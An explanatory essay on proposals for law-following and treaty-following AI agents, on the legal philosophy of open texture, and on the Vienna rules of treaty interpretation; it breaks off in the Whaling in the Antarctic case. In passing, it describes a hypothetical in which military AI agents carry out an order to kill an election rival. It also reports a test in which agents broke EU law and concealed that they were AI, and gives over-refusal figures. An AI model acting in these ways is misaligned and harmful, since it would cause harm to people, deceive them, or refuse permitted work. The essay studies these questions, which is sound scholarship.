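# Open texture in treaty language and the limits of turning law into AI refusal rules

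## The proposal that AI agents refuse what a treaty forbids

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Treaties limit weapons, set tariffs, protect prisoners of war and divide up fishing grounds. Each treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it, and those states rely on people such as ministers, officers and customs inspectors to carry it out. Some lawyers expect governments to hand a growing part of this work to AI systems, and propose building those systems to refuse to do what a named treaty forbids. But treaty terms leave some cases undecided, and a system partway through a task must either act or refuse even in those cases.

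A national court can decide what a statute means even if the parties object, but an international court may hear a dispute only if every state involved has consented, as Vermeer and Akande (2019) explain in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*. Two states can make a special agreement to send a dispute to a court after it arises. They can also consent in advance, through a treaty clause that lets any party refer disputes about the treaty's meaning to a particular tribunal. Or a state can file a general declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, towards any other state that has done the same. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 of its 193 members as having done so, and declarations commonly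 carry reservations.

Treaties' own clauses fill only part of the gap. Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, drew a random sample of agreements from four issue areas and found that about half had any provision for resolving disputes. Such a provision may offer only negotiation, or conciliation, which ends in a nonbinding recommendation. Vermeer and Akande count 150 contentious cases that the International Court of Justice received from its founding in 1946 to December 2019, or about two a year.

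### Agents, refusals and two ways to go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out instructions given in ordinary language by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, running software, sending messages or placing orders, without needing detailed direction at each step. The person or body whose instructions it follows is its principal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) have in mind a very capable agent, one "that can do anything a human can do in front of a computer" as well as an expert would.

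An AI agent refuses when it declines an instruction or drops a step it had planned for carrying one out. It may explain why or suggest an alternative, but it does not take the action. A refusal rule is an instruction or a trained disposition that makes an AI decline a whole class of actions. Suppose a treaty forbids cyberattacks on "critical infrastructure". If an agent declines to test the defences of its own state's power grid, which the treaty allows, that is a false refusal. If it shuts down a neighbour's waterworks, that is a missed breach. A developer can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so AI companies track both. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which correctly refused between 85 and 99 percent of requests that broke the company's content rules but complied with only 71 to 85 percent of those that did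 not.

### From coded rules to agents that read

The idea of machines with laws built in goes back at least to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Legal scholars who took it up mostly imagined programmers reducing a statute to a small, fixed set of formal rules and writing those into the software before anyone switched it on. This works for a speed limit but not for much of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite earlier writers who doubted the approach, including Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observed that if a court orders a robot not to take race into account, somebody still has to translate the order into code.

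Large language models, the systems trained on text that drive today's agents, can now read a statute or treaty as its drafters wrote it, search for related rulings, and reason in words about whether a planned action complies. So O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have a general disposition to obey the law instead of a list of coded commands. This removes the need to translate the law into code, but the agent must now decide what an unclear term covers, as the programmer used to, and must do so during the task each time the term matters.

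### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following AI as an agent that obeys its principal except where that would break the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is loyal only to its principal. A henchman may keep the law most of the time because getting caught would hurt the principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks the law when that would benefit the principal. In one of the article's invented scenarios, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers would have had a duty to disobey, and conscience or fear of prison would have given some of them another reason to refuse.

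The authors think the case is strongest in government settings like that one. Lawsuits and prosecutions deter private wrongdoers, but immunity rules often shield governments and their staff, so a safeguard that works before the act is worth more there. The authors would have the law require agents to have this safeguard in high-stakes settings, above all in government, perhaps with proof of compliance before deployment. They give priority to the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law over niche rules, and they leave open whether an agent may sometimes take an action it judges might be illegal.

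Laws impose duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so it currently has no legal duties to obey. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an agent to follow the law to telling cows to do so. The proposal therefore needs one change in the law, and O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest placing duties directly on agents without granting them any rights.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list several advantages of law over morality as a basis for AI refusals. Elected bodies made the law, it comes from a short list of recognised sources, and it tends to be more precise than moral principle. It also has established procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. This last advantage depends heavily on domestic courts.

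### Treaty-following AI

*Law-Following AI 3* (O'Keefe, 2022) was an early extension of the idea from statutes to agreements between rivals. It describes two leading AI firms that want to share future profits so that neither has to race ahead at the expense of safety. Each fears that the other will build an agent that secretly pays its own firm's shareholders with money the partner can never reach. The paper suggests that both firms use only law-following agents, let a neutral third party inspect them, and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. Two states considering a truce in AI development would face the same problem.

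*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey their principals except where that would breach a named treaty. Before acting, a treaty-following AI checks its plan against the treaty's text, estimates how likely a breach is, and refuses if the risk is above a level the parties have accepted. The proposal covers agents that states deploy for logistics, economic planning, intelligence or war, but not those of private companies. It starts with new treaties on advanced AI. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the same method could serve trade, arms control or human rights treaties, but they leave that for later work.

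The proposal aims to solve a problem of trust. If a state's agents break a treaty on their own initiative because doing so helps the state, the other side cannot tell this from a breach that someone ordered, and it will tend to assume the breach was ordered. A government that means to keep its word then has no way to prove it. Inspectors could in principle watch how each side instructs its agents, but that would expose secrets, and fear of such exposure has defeated arms control agreements before. Building the limits into the agents reduces the need for inspection, though each party must still check that the other is using the agents it promised to use.

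This proposal is more modest than the one for law-following AI in that Maas and Olasunkanmi place no legal duty on the agent. The duty stays with the state, and the treaty text works as a design constraint, much like the written principles that AI companies already train their models to follow. The proposal is also more demanding, because a treaty-following agent may be applying words that no court has interpreted or has jurisdiction to interpret, whereas a country's courts can rule that a law-following agent has misread a criminal statute.

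O'Keefe and colleagues call the agents of their day "brittle and unreliable in various respects" and direct their proposal at later, more capable ones. Maas and Olasunkanmi likewise say that current agents are likely "too brittle, unreliable, and technically limited in key respects" to put their framework directly into practice. Both statements date from 2025, and newer systems have since replaced the ones they describe, so neither settles whether agents are good enough now. But because both proposals acknowledge these limits, evidence that agents performed poorly in 2025 does not refute either one.

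### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can share the aim and still doubt that a refusal rule based on a treaty will achieve it. The argument has five premises.

1. Treaty terms leave some cases undecided. Lawyers call this open texture: however carefully drafters define a term, it can meet a case that the definition does not decide. A power grid is critical infrastructure. Whether the firm that prints a hospital's bills is critical infrastructure is open to argument.
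2. Better drafting cannot remove all such cases. Because agents can read very long documents, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest far more detailed treaties, with obligations tailored to single military bases or undersea cables. They also concede that longer texts can bring new ambiguities, and that negotiators short of time may agree only on generalities.
3. A refusal rule must answer every case anyway. Diplomats can leave a question open for decades. An agent with orders to run an operation tonight either runs it or does not, and each outcome treats the question as settled.
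4. AI answers in such cases are unreliable. Training on human approval can push a model towards what its user wants to hear, so the agents of two rival states may each lean towards their own side's reading. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, adds a dilemma. An agent that keeps to the letter of a rule may find the nearest harmful act that the wording misses, while one that keeps to its spirit must judge what the rule is for, and that brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid.
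5. No authority corrects the answers in time. Most treaty questions never reach a tribunal, and a judgment that arrives years later does not undo a cyberattack.

If all five hold, the agent's guess decides what the treaty means in the undecided cases, and the other party gains much less assurance than it bargained for.

Every legal system has undecided cases, including those that people run without any AI, so the first two premises alone do little to weaken the proposal. The argument also depends on the agent being unable to leave the question open, answering it badly, and going uncorrected. A tribunal that replied within the hour would make the argument much weaker, even if agents stayed poor at hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, but they point out that even in domestic law, many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever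 to come before a court. The same is ordinarily true of treaty rules.

### The case for the proposal

Defenders can first argue that hard cases are rare. Most of what a state's agents do, such as ordering fuel, translating cables or patching servers, is nowhere near forbidden by any treaty, and the acts that other states fear most are clear violations. Lawyers distinguish a term's core, the cases it plainly covers, from its penumbra, where its application is open to argument. An agent that never attacks a neighbour's power grid has given the neighbour most of what it wanted, even if it struggles with the case of the billing firm. The claim that hard cases are rare is a judgement rather than a count, but it is reasonable for a treaty whose central prohibitions are clear.

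The proposal assumes that agents refuse in the plain cases. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) reports a test in which models ran simulated business tasks where following instructions would break EU law on AI or data protection. In one task, an executive's assistant had to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it was an AI. Average compliance with the law was 31 percent. It rose to 44 percent when the testers told the agents to obey EU law and supplied the text with worked examples of the breaches to avoid, and the best model reached about 70 percent. As a reader commented under the post, these agents had received contradictory orders, to obey the law and to do something unlawful, but a treaty-following agent is meant to resolve that conflict in favour of the law. The test covered only written instructions,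 so it doesn't show how agents trained to obey the law would behave. It does suggest that agents can miss breaches for reasons other than unclear wording.

The next reply is that human officials face the same doubts. A naval officer or an export licensing clerk also has to act on terms that do not decide the case. States already have trouble getting their own staff to keep treaties, as Maas and Olasunkanmi note. Nobody can check that a judge's published reasons were the real ones, so people look for consistency across similar cases, and they could assess an agent the same way. On this view the fair test is whether the agent does worse than the official it replaces. Perfect obedience may not even be desirable. Participants at the law-following AI workshop pointed out that people resent the perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. The sceptic's best response is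 that one clerk's misreading affects one desk, whereas a government may run thousands of copies of the same agent, all making the same mistake at once.

An agent can also ask for an interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues expect their agents to consult human lawyers in some situations, but not on every legal question, since that would remove most of the speed that makes agents useful. This challenges the premise that a refusal rule must answer every case, because an agent can pause and refer a question without settling it permanently. How much this helps depends on whom the agent asks. Its own government's lawyers may be more reliable than the agent, but they give one party's reading, which the other party has little reason to accept. Maas and Olasunkanmi would let states attach to the treaty an arbitral body whose rulings both sides' agents would consult.

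The parties can agree on a default for cases where an agent has nobody to ask. The 2022 proposal for rival AI firms included a term that any ambiguity in the agreement counts in favour of more constraint on the agents. Under that term, an agent only has to notice that the meaning of "critical infrastructure" is in doubt, and then hold back. This leads to more false refusals, which a state may gladly accept if its rival accepts them too. The default works less well where a treaty requires action, such as defending an ally or sharing the benefits of AI, because an agent may breach the treaty by holding back.

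## Open texture and how it differs from vagueness and ambiguity

An agent that holds back whenever a treaty's meaning is in doubt must first recognise the doubt, and treaty words can be doubtful in several ways. Drafters can remove some of these doubts by choosing their words more carefully, but not those that come from open texture, on which the sceptic's argument rests. The idea of open texture began in the philosophy of language in the 1940s, and the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought it into law.

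### Waismann's cat

The Viennese philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in "Verifiability", a 1945 symposium paper, to argue against verificationism, the theory that the meaning of a statement lies in the method for checking whether it is true. Waismann asked what it would take to check that there is a cat next door. Someone can go and look, stroke the animal and hear it purr. But the animal might later grow to a gigantic size, or come back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" does not settle whether it would then be a cat with extraordinary powers or something else, because nobody has ever needed to decide. Waismann made the same point about gold, which chemists of his day could identify by its spectrum. A substance might pass every test for gold and also give off a new kind of radiation. He granted that such things do not happen, but his argument required only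 that they could. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) reproduce the main passages in *Open Texture and Analyticity*.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People already use a vague word, such as "heap" or "pink", in a fluctuating way, whereas they may apply an open-textured word, such as "gold", without hesitation. "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot," he wrote. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the remedy with "tall", which speakers could agree to apply to a man if he measures at least 1.835 metres. No such agreement would fix "gold", since nobody knows where the next doubt will come from. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, adopts Waismann's shorthand, the possibility of vagueness, for a word that is clear now but could become unclear. Mathematical terms do not have open texture, because once someone has given the sides and angles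 of a triangle, no discovery about the world can cast doubt on the description.

Shapiro and Roberts define open texture more exactly. A predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the facts about the world determine whether *P* applies to *a*. Established use includes every past attempt to define the word, so a better dictionary would not settle the question, and neither would a closer look at the object.

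Some cases of this kind have arisen. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother". The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, until medicine made it possible for them to be different people. Speakers can respond by deciding that one of the women is the mother, by letting the word take on two senses, or by coining new terms such as "gestational mother". Each of these responses is a new decision about language.

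Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's account of natural kinds raises a serious objection to the gold example. They argued that words for natural kinds refer to whatever underlying nature the familiar samples share. On that view, the strange substance either is gold or is not, and scientists will find out which. Shapiro and Roberts leave the metaphysics open but point out that people classify things for many purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have reason to group them with oranges. For treaties, the objection matters mainly for a few scientific terms, such as "plutonium". "Vessel", "weapon" and "infrastructure" name things that people make and use, which have no hidden nature for scientists to discover.

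### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart used the example to separate a word's core from its penumbra. He argued that a general word must have a core, or nobody could communicate with it. Cases in the penumbra share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic alone cannot settle them. Deducing that skates are forbidden requires the premise that skates are vehicles, which is the point in dispute, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

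Hart was answering the American legal realists, who had stressed how often the law leaves judges free to choose. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought many of them had studied too many difficult appeals and overlooked the many cases that nobody bothers to litigate. Hart's example therefore shows why some cases stay open, but it also supports the claim by defenders of treaty-following AI that most do not.

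In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart adopted Waismann's term and gave two reasons why no legislature could write a rule that settles every case in advance. The first is that nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The second is that the rule-makers' own aims are partly unformed. A council that bans vehicles has chosen peace and quiet over cars, but it has not considered whether peace and quiet should also outweigh a child's use of an electric toy car. Whoever settles that question later makes the aim more definite and also settles what "vehicle" means in this rule. Hart argued that rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they too consist of general words. His point would apply equally to the Vienna rules, the articles of the 1969 Vienna Convention that govern how to read treaties.

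A legal system can try to avoid such choices through formalism. Officials pick some features of the plain case, such as wheels and a motor, and treat everything that has them as a vehicle, whatever the consequences. Hart accepted that this makes the law more predictable, but he objected that it means deciding future cases "in the dark", and so catches some that the rule-makers would have wanted to leave out. He did not think the alternative was arbitrary, because the person deciding asks whether the new case is close enough to the plain one in relevant respects, and the rule's purpose helps to show which respects are relevant.

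Past decisions can shrink the penumbra. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) draws on the philosopher John Horty's account, in which each ruling ranks one reason above another. Suppose a court has banned mopeds from the park because their speed endangers pedestrians, and has held that this outweighs their recreational use. A later court must then ban a motor scooter that is just as dangerous, and must allow a child's tricycle. An ambulance raises a reason no court has weighed, so the next court is free to decide either way. Domestic courts build up such rankings over many years, but international courts hear so few disputes that they have ranked hardly any reasons for most treaty words.

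### One treaty word and six features of legal language

Suppose two states agree that neither state's vessels may enter a disputed bay. They borrow their definition from the 1972 collision regulations, a treaty on navigation at sea, which defines a vessel as any water craft used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on water. The table uses "vessel" to illustrate open texture and five features that people often confuse with it.

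| Feature | What is in doubt | Example from the bay | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Which of a word's separate meanings the parties intended | "Vessel" can mean a ship or a container, such as the pressure vessel of a nuclear reactor | The definition, which picks out the ship |
| Vagueness | Where on a scale the word stops applying | A moored hulk slowly rots. When does it cease to be capable of transportation? | A threshold, such as staying afloat with 100 kilograms on board |
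| Generality | Nothing: the word clearly covers many different things | A supertanker and a canoe are both vessels | Nothing needs settling, though the parties can exempt canoes if they wish |
| Contested value term | What a shared value requires | The parties later admit vessels with "peaceful purposes", and a naval ship arrives to map the seabed. They agree on what it is doing and disagree on whether that is peaceful | Agreement about the value, or a body that both accept as judge |
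| Defeasibility | Whether the rule gives way although its words clearly apply | A trawler crosses the bay to get a dying sailor to hospital | An exception for rescue, although other good reasons to enter will turn up |
| Open texture | Whether the word applies to a case the definition did not provide for | An uncrewed glider drifts in for months, carrying only its own sensors. Is it a means of transportation? | A fresh decision by the parties, which leaves the next invention open |

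An agent needs to tell these apart because they call for different responses. It can often resolve an ambiguity by reading the rest of the treaty, and it can handle vagueness by staying well within the clear part of the scale. Neither method helps with the glider. Defeasibility is the easiest to miss because nothing in the wording looks unclear, so an agent that checks only for doubtful words will confidently turn the trawler back.

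These features are harder to separate than a table suggests. Philosophers today commonly treat borderline cases as the mark of vagueness, and the glider is certainly a borderline case. Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether open texture is a kind of vagueness. Thornton points out that Hart wrote of "a fringe of vagueness or 'open texture'" as though the two were the same. Whatever the labels, the cases differ in practice because the drafters knew about rotting hulks and could have set a threshold, but had no reason to think about the glider.

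### Does purpose fix even the core?

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller accepted that some cases are easy but denied that the meaning of words makes them easy. He argued that people exclude the car without hesitation only because doing so serves every likely purpose of the rule, whether quiet or the safety of pedestrians. He then asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it.

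His other example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man, waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, sits upright and snores gently. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law covers the first man but not the second. Fuller suggested that a judge who convicted the second man and acquitted the first would still be faithful to the law.

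Schauer replies that the truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Words must therefore carry some meaning before anyone asks about purpose, and people constantly understand sentences that are new to them. He thinks the station is the better example, because the snoring passenger is undeniably asleep, while a truck fixed to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle. Schauer thinks the real issue is whether officials may depart from clear words when the result is bad, and legal systems can differ on that. The debate continues, and a reviewer of his article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, began it convinced that Hart was right and finished it agreeing with Fuller.

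Schauer's reply succeeds on the narrow point about language. On his reading, Fuller's examples are what the table calls defeasibility, where the words are clear and the doubt is whether the rule should yield. Fuller's challenge is still a problem for treaties, because the parties may have signed for different reasons. One state may want the bay closed to protect fish, and the other to keep a rival's navy away from its coast. If every application depends on purpose, a disagreement about purpose could create doubt about cases that looked plain. But Fuller's own account of the car limits this problem. A warship that chases off the fishing patrol and anchors in the bay works against both purposes. An agent could treat a case as core when the words apply and every plausible purpose supports applying the rule. This core would be smaller than Hart's, but both he and Fuller could accept it.

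### Do hard cases have right answers?

Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that judges in hard cases choose between open alternatives. In his view, the law contains principles as well as rules, and a judge should look for the decision that best fits and justifies the legal record as a whole. He held that this decision is the right answer even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction.

Dworkin's best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. Schauer notes that the majority and the dissent both accepted that the statute's plain words gave Palmer the property. The majority still denied it to him, on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges were working out what the law already required.

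*Interpreting Legal Texts* (2023) offers a more limited reason to think that a legal text can settle questions its literal wording does not. What a speaker says by uttering a sentence often goes beyond the sentence's literal meaning, and the same is true of legal texts. Other principles fill the gap, so a judge who finds that the literal meaning doesn't settle a case is not yet entitled to rewrite the law. There can still be hard cases, in which even the full content of the text doesn't determine an outcome.

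One reply to Dworkin is that principles are general too, and can conflict or fail to settle a case just as rules can. His method is also hard to apply to treaties, because it needs a substantial record of past decisions and a community whose principles a judge can draw on. A treaty between two rivals may have no rulings behind it and few shared principles beyond keeping one's word. Even if there is a right answer about the glider, neither state can show the other that it has found it. Dworkin never claimed that right answers were provable, so this doesn't refute him, but his view gives the parties little of the assurance they wanted from the treaty.

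### Is the openness in language or in law?

Hart credited Waismann with the term, but Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart used it for something else. Waismann's cases are bizarre, like the giant cat or a friend who vanishes and reappears, while Hart's are roller skates and toy cars, which any council could have thought of when it wrote the rule. The two ideas are close only when an extremely careful drafter has already listed and classified dozens of objects, leaving only real surprises.

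Bix also thinks that readers have mistaken the basis of Hart's argument. Hart conceded that judges could freeze a word's meaning to avoid having to choose, but he objected to the consequences. He therefore argued for leaving judges some discretion because rules work best that way, not because language makes it unavoidable. Thornton agrees that Hart and Waismann described different things and blames the translation. Waismann's German phrase means "porosity of concepts", but the English "open texture" leaves out "concepts", which allowed lawyers to apply the term to rules.

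Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, considers the further claim that law is open beyond its language because legal rules are always defeasible. He answers that defeasibility depends on the legal system. Some systems may let officials add exceptions to a clear rule and others may not, but both are still law. *Vagueness in Law*, by contrast, defends the view that the law's non-linguistic resources are commonly vague as well, so doubts would remain even if every text were precise.

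This dispute matters to anyone designing a refusal rule. If Schauer is right, the parties can decide how literally their agents should apply a rule. They can forbid exceptions and accept that a trawler with a dying sailor aboard will sometimes have to turn round, but that instruction won't settle whether the word "vessel" covers a future invention. If Bix is right about Hart, much of what lawyers call open texture consists of cases that the drafters could have foreseen. Longer treaties of the kind Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest would then remove a good deal of it, but drafters would also be doing what Hart warned about, deciding cases before they know what those cases involve.

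### An answer to find or a choice to make

A language model learns from what people have written, but on Shapiro and Roberts's definition, nothing people have said or done so far settles an open-textured case. More training data of the same kind therefore cannot settle it either. The model will still produce an answer, probably by comparing the new case with familiar ones. Hart's judge also compares cases, but has the authority to choose. When a model does the same, readers can easily mistake its choice for a finding. A model might still predict well how a particular court would rule, and later events could show whether it was correct, but it would then be forecasting the court's choice, which does not settle the case.

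Hart and Dworkin's disagreement is clearest when the agents of two rival states differ over the glider. If Dworkin is right, at least one agent has made a mistake, and more capable agents should make fewer. If Hart is right, both may have reasoned faultlessly, and they will disagree until someone with authority settles the question. Even if agents agreed more as they improved, that would not prove there had been an answer to find, because agents with similar training could agree out of shared habits.

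It can be difficult to tell ignorance from indeterminacy, because an agent may be unsure either when it has missed something or when there is nothing more to know. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. An agent that confuses the two will either keep searching for an answer that does not exist or give up on one that does. The distinction also affects how to grade an agent. On any of these views, an answer key makes sense for core cases, but it makes sense in the penumbra only if Dworkin is right. Otherwise the grader can check whether the agent noticed that the case was open and gave reasons relevant to the rule, but cannot mark its verdict true or false.

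Heydari and Leowald build this division into a proposed design for legal AI. A language model translates legal rules into a formal language, and a separate program checks the result. Where the law leaves no room for interpretation, as with a filing deadline, the checker guarantees that the answer follows from the formal version of the rules. For open-textured questions, it certifies only that the argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the last, so people may still dispute the premises. The formal language can also return an error instead of an answer, with separate errors for conflicting exceptions and for gaps in the rules. Heydari and Leowald want the system to be correct wherever the law has a determinate answer and to identify the point of contention otherwise, which on Hart's view is all anyone could reasonably ask.

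Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that a judge must deliver a judgment even where the law has a gap, and may not declare the matter unclear. A refusal rule puts similar pressure on an agent to reach a verdict, and current research gives some reason for caution about this. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, report that leading models agree to some extent with human judgments about what legal words cover, but can give implausible answers when the question allows only yes or no. They think such models would be more useful for generating arguments on both sides for a human judge to weigh.

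## How treaties are interpreted and where the method runs out

When the agents of two rival states disagree about whether a glider is a "vessel", they can use international law's method for reading treaties instead of relying on their own sense of the word. Lawyers on both sides would follow this method. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets it out in Articles 31 to 33, known as the Vienna rules. International courts also apply these articles to older treaties and to states that never joined the Convention, because they regard them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they are obliged to.

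Even easy cases require interpretation. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, point out that people who apply a rule must already have some understanding of its scope. An agent that turns a supertanker away under a rule barring vessels from a bay has interpreted "vessel", even if it didn't consciously consider the word's meaning.

### The steps of the Vienna rules

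The first sentence of Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The drafters titled the article "General rule of interpretation", in the singular, because they wanted readers to weigh these elements together rather than in ranked order. The International Law Commission, the group of jurists who prepared the Convention for the United Nations, compared the process to throwing everything into a crucible. The elements are still easier to understand one at a time, using the bay as an example.

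Good faith rules out readings that fit a treaty's words but defeat what the parties agreed. Suppose one state tows barges into the bay and argues that a craft without an engine is not a means of transportation. An interpreter has to find out whether the government believes this reading or adopted it for convenience. An AI agent can check whether its own reading would leave the ban with any effect, but it may be unable to learn why its government prefers a particular reading.

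A word's ordinary meaning depends on how informed readers use it in that kind of setting. The evidence includes dictionaries, other treaties and general usage, and a language model has been trained on more of this material than any lawyer has read. The interpreter must also decide which period's usage counts, because the word's meaning may have changed since the treaty was signed.

Context covers the treaty's whole text, including the preamble and annexes. It also covers any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any document that some of them drew up in that connection and the others accepted as related to the treaty. If the two foreign ministers exchanged letters at the signing, agreeing that weather buoys are not vessels, those letters would be valuable evidence about the glider, but an agent that had only the treaty text would miss them.

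To establish a treaty's object and purpose, an interpreter usually starts from the preamble and the treaty's overall design. This works best when the parties wanted the same thing. If one state wanted to protect fish in the bay and the other wanted to prevent submarine surveillance, their purposes support opposite answers about whether the treaty allows an underwater glider, which harms no fish but might be listening for submarines.

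The interpreter must then look at what happened after the signing. If the parties agreed on how to read a term, that agreement counts even if they never amended the treaty. Subsequent practice, meaning what the parties do in applying the treaty, also counts when it shows that they agree about its meaning. Suppose both states have sent gliders into the bay for five summers, each knowing about the other's, and neither has protested. Their practice is good evidence that the ban does not cover gliders. If only one state has sent them and the other has not noticed, the practice shows only the first state's opinion. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that silence may amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for some reaction. An interpreter therefore needs to know what each government knew at the time and whether it had reason to object.

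An agent is more likely to lack evidence at this step than at any earlier one. Governments keep patrol logs and diplomatic protests in their archives, many of these records are secret, and an agent working for one state will rarely see the other state's files. Someone could also give it falsified records of practice.

Article 31 also requires interpreters to consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties. For example, the duty to rescue people at sea would help the trawler that crosses the bay with a dying sailor. To find the rules that apply, an agent must check which treaties both states have joined and what reservations each has made. Most of this information is in public registers. Finally, a term has a special meaning if it can be shown that the parties intended one. A state that claims the negotiators used "vessel" among themselves only for crewed ships has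 to prove it.

Article 32 covers supplementary means of interpretation, chiefly the preparatory work (the drafts, proposals and minutes of the negotiation) and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may use these to confirm a reading reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. The interpreter is looking for an understanding that the negotiators shared, which a speech by one delegate does not prove. Large conferences usually publish their records, but two governments negotiating a bilateral treaty may keep no joint record, only private notes that conflict.

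Article 33 covers treaties in several languages. Each version that the parties adopted as official, called an authentic text, has equal authority unless they agreed that one should prevail. The interpreter presumes that the terms have the same meaning in every authentic text. If the texts differ in meaning and Articles 31 and 32 do not remove the difference, the interpreter must adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in view of the treaty's object and purpose.

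In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi consider both having agents apply the default Vienna rules and writing special rules of interpretation into the treaty. They picture the treaty as a stable, certified text that both sides' agents consult. But much of what an interpreter consults under the Vienna rules lies outside the text, and some of it keeps changing. The parties could attach a shared file of side letters, later agreements and accepted practice, and update it together. This would help, although the file would contain only what both governments were willing to disclose.

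### Why treaties are more open than statutes

Treaty negotiators need each state's consent, whereas a legislature can outvote a statute's opponents. When negotiators cannot agree on a point, they often settle for words that every delegation can defend at home. For example, Article VI of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", but sets no date. States with and without nuclear weapons could both sign that. This openness differs from the kind that Waismann described, because the negotiators see the question and deliberately leave it unanswered. An interpreter who looks for their common intention may find that they had none on that point.

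Differences between a treaty's authentic language versions add further doubt about its meaning. In the 2001 *LaGrand* case between Germany and the United States, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether its own interim orders are binding. The English version of its Statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", while the French says "doivent être prises", or "must be taken". The wording alone did not settle the matter, so the Court turned to the Statute's purpose and held that the orders are binding. A language model can compare versions much faster than a human team, but it may give too much weight to the English version if most of its training text is in English.

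Courts also clarify treaties much less than they clarify statutes, and a judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the states in the case. For the most part, each government interprets a treaty for itself and acts on that interpretation. Other governments can protest, but their interpretations have no more authority than its own.

A treaty may not impose the same rules on every party. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a state can exempt itself from a new rule by objecting to it. As the International Court of Justice noted in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan objected to the rule that created a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean, so for Japan the sanctuary does not protect minke whales. An agent that knew the rule but not the objection would refuse something the treaty allows its state to do.

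### Whaling in the Antarctic

The same judgment shows how the method works in practice and how much a court may have to add to it. The 1946 convention has a short main text and a Schedule of detailed rules. The International Whaling Commission, on which every party has one member, can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority. In 1982 the Commission voted to reduce catch limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season. However, Article VIII of the convention allows any government to issue its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government may attach whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and the convention's other rules do not apply to whales killed in accordance with the article.

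Japan objected to the moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme called JARPA the following season. The programme killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. A larger successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in May 2010, and New Zealand intervened. The case depended almost entirely on whether JARPA II's whaling was "for purposes of scientific research", because whaling outside Article VIII would break the moratorium.

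The two states disagreed at almost every step of the Vienna rules:

- **Context.** Japan first argued that Article VIII stood apart from the rest of the convention. It later accepted that the parts had to be consistent. Australia called the article a limited exception, which could not be allowed to undermine the conservation measures.
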